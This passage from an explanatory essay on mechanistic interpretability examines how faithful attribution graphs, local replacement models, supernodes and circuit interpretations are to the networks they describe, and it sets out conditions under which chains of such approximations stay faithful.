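Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt to follow the network more closely. They fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalization layers at their values from the original run. They also add the transcoder's error to each MLP output as a constant. The activations and outputs then match the network's exactly because, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, these *error nodes* make up for whatever the transcoder misses.

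The digit example shows how little this exactness proves. Suppose a replacement for the network computes S as 2b instead of a + b. On (1, 2, 2) it gives 4 instead of 3, so the error node is −1 and the corrected value is exactly 3. If an experimenter then changes b to 5, the network's S rises to 6, but the error node stays at −1 and the replacement's S rises to 9. An error node makes any replacement, even one without features, exact on the prompt where the error was computed. The link is therefore exact, but only for the empty intervention.

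Ameisen and colleagues therefore disturb both models in the same way and compare the changes. One layer after the disturbance, the changes have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grows over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverge more than their directions. The researchers suspect the fixed scaling factors are responsible, since the network would normally rescale activations that grow too large.

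They also suppressed each feature in the original network on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good, but some of this agreement is automatic. When attention is fixed, one feature affects the next along fixed linear paths, so suppressing feature A has almost exactly the predicted direct effect on feature B. The researchers point out that the real test is whether the change in B then affects C and the output as predicted.

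All these tests also held attention fixed in the original network, so they leave out any effect a disturbance has by changing where the network attends. Sometimes that is the effect we want to understand. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It doesn't show how the network identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depends on attention.

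### From graphs to concepts

Researchers often summarize a graph with a *replacement score*, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input through features rather than ending at an error node. A *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers calculate the replacement score from the graph without intervening on the network, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the replacement model matches the network on 80% of prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* classifies the score as a measure of reconstruction.

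The two scores show how losses build up along a path. On one example prompt, the completeness score is 0.80 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for a set of separate transcoders for each layer. The replacement scores are much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37, probably because separate transcoders need more steps to get from input to output. In another comparison by the same researchers, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

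Pruning loses more, as the default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lower the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers may then interpret something even smaller. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related study of feature circuits in which the interpreted circuits scored only 0.21 on faithfulness, where 1 usually means the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.

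Grouping features into supernodes adds another approximation. When the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Grouping them is reasonable here because only the word's first letter matters. But Ameisen and colleagues plot the supernode's total activation, which can hide differences that matter downstream. They generally look only for effects with the same sign.

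They tested the whole chain by suppressing supernodes in the original network. They didn't measure how coherent the groups are, or whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the output, since the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting features. On the problem 36 + 59, suppressing the supernode for numbers ending in 6 makes Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The new units digit is what the network would get by adding 9 to 9. By that logic, suppressing the supernode for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answers 91. The diagram therefore predicts that the units digit will change and the tens digit won't, but it doesn't reliably predict the new units digit.

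The test setup also favoured success. The researchers usually tried several layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed. An output can change simply because the disturbance is large. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes a control for this, comparing each group of features with a random set of the same size, drawn from ungrouped features in the same layers.

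Supernodes may also not carry over from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say 'during'" supernode would therefore contain different features on different prompts, and a test on one prompt would provide little evidence about the others.

### A circuit and its interpretation

Many researchers use a shorter chain, from a network to a circuit to an interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines both links. A circuit for a task is a causal model whose output equals the network's on every input in the task. An interpretation is *η-faithful* if it abstracts the circuit and its output differs from the circuit's by at most η on those inputs.

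The interpretation's output accuracy carries over from the circuit to the network. Since the circuit has the same outputs as the network, an interpretation within η of the circuit is also within η of the network on every input in the task. Circuits found in practice usually match the network only approximately, and if a circuit is within ε of the network, the interpretation is within ε + η. These bounds apply to the network's raw output, which for a language model is a score for every possible next token. If the two highest scores differ by only 0.01, an error of 0.01 can change the predicted token.

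The chain can still be wrong about the intermediate steps, because η compares only outputs and the definition of a circuit involves no interventions on the network. Read literally, the definition allows the middle model, with its total written in the network's output format, to be a circuit of any network that adds three digits correctly, including one that memorized the 1,000 answers. The middle model is also an interpretation of itself with η = 0. Both links are then perfect, even though the memorizing network has no S to intervene on.

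The definition also requires the interpretation to abstract the circuit under an alignment. This constrains the steps inside the circuit, but those steps don't have to be steps of the network.

In practice, researchers find circuits by removing or replacing parts of the network and leaving out those that barely affect the output. This covers interventions on the parts outside the circuit, whereas the interpretation is mostly about what happens when someone intervenes on the parts inside it. If an experimenter changes a part inside the circuit while the rest of the network is running, the parts outside may respond too. Ameisen and colleagues mention that when a feature is perturbed, components that were inactive at first could dampen the effect. To connect the link from network to circuit with the link from circuit to interpretation, researchers would have to intervene on the circuit's parts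 within the complete network.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also proposes to carry interpretations from one network to another, so that researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one. Two interpretations are equivalent if the same causal models implement both. To estimate equivalence without knowing the interpretations, the paper's algorithm makes variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit. The resulting score, called *congruity*, is high if a network's activations resemble those of the other network at least as much as those of its own variants.

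The method worked well on networks whose programs were known. The researchers wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 neural networks from each. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different programs that both sort the numbers, and 0.01 between a program that sorts and one that counts.

On a task where pretrained models had to work out who receives an object in a sentence, the average was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The researchers conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to interpret the much larger Pythia-2.8B. An earlier circuit study also found that these two models share an interpretation.

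This extra link concerns only whether two networks work alike, not whether the small model's interpretation is correct, so it passes on any mistakes in that interpretation. Congruity also isn't transitive. Two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, which the researchers could not explain. With a lenient threshold, a series of pairwise comparisons could therefore connect networks that use different circuits.

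### Four conditions for inheritance

The earlier results on errors and accuracies amount to four conditions under which a chain inherits the faithfulness of its links. The three kinds of chain meet them to different degrees:

| Condition | Distributed alignment search | Attribution graphs | Circuit and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each link covers the interventions that the next link uses | yes, on the rotated coordinates | no, the exact link covers one undisturbed run | for ordinary inputs only |
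| Each test uses the inputs and interventions that the links below produce | yes, one test covers both links | no, layers see altered activations and steering uses unusual values | yes, if both links use the same task |
| The measures of error combine | yes, as failure rates | no | yes, for outputs |
| Later translations don't stretch earlier errors | yes, there is no earlier error | unknown for supernodes | for raw scores, but not for the predicted token |

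The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ameisen and colleagues note that many of their steering experiments worked even though the local replacement model diverges from the network within a few layers. Predictions about the direction of an effect can be correct despite errors that would make predictions about its size wrong.

The third condition is the easiest for attribution graphs to meet. At present, researchers measure different steps with a match rate, a cosine similarity, a correlation and scores computed inside the graph, and these can't be added together. Even when two steps both use correlation, the guarantee for the chain can be weak. If the effects predicted by the supernodes had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, and that influence had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects in the network, the correlation between the supernodes' predictions and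 the network's effects could be as low as 2 × 0.72² − 1, or about 0.04. Two cosine similarities of 0.8 likewise guarantee only 0.28.

Failure rates would work better. For example, researchers could report how often suppressing a feature or supernode fails to cut by at least half the activations it should lower according to the graph. If both tests used the same interventions, the sum of the graph's and the supernodes' failure rates would be an upper bound on the failure rate of the whole chain.

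Matching the interventions is harder. Holding attention fixed makes the effects between features linear, and the graphs would be much more complicated otherwise. Researchers can state this restriction, but the interventions people care about, such as changing a word in the prompt, usually change attention too.

### Testing the links or the whole chain

As with the parity model, the main advantage of testing links separately is that failures are easier to locate. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request for malware written in scrambled text. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the failure is in the transcoder. In the multiple-choice example, the transcoder may work well and the problem is the fixed attention, which needs a different remedy.

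Separate links can also be reused. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, would take about 210 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. A transcoder with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. Other researchers can then use the trained transcoder on any prompt, so it makes sense to test it thoroughly. But the tests need to cover what later users will do with it, and a match rate on ordinary text is of little use to someone who wants to suppress features.

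A test of the whole chain doesn't depend on any of the four conditions. It compares the last model directly with the network, so the result includes the effect of errors that cancel or reinforce each other. It also often takes little compute, because the last model is small and a researcher only needs to run the network. Distributed alignment search tests the whole chain by default, and the steering experiments with supernodes are rougher tests of the same kind.

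However, a chain can pass such a test even if its middle levels are wrong, just as the faulty model that adds 2 to every total still gives the right parities. Attribution graphs are a more realistic example. For an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the counterpart of Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer show a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder shows Copenhagen features only in the first layer, and these contribute directly to many later features. If suppressing "Copenhagen" makes "Denmark" less likely, both descriptions pass, although they differ on whether the network builds up the concept over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it does, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter path is unfaithful to the network's mechanism.

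The direct test is enough to show that suppressing a concept changes an answer, but explaining how the network gets from one concept to the next also requires testing the middle model.

Researchers can often do both with the same experiments. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in their graphs on 20 prompts to test individual connections. Suppressing whole supernodes on the same prompts, with random groups of features as controls, would test the final diagrams under the same conditions as the graphs they were built from. It would also show how much of the error comes from grouping the features by hand, the only step in the pipeline that nobody has measured.
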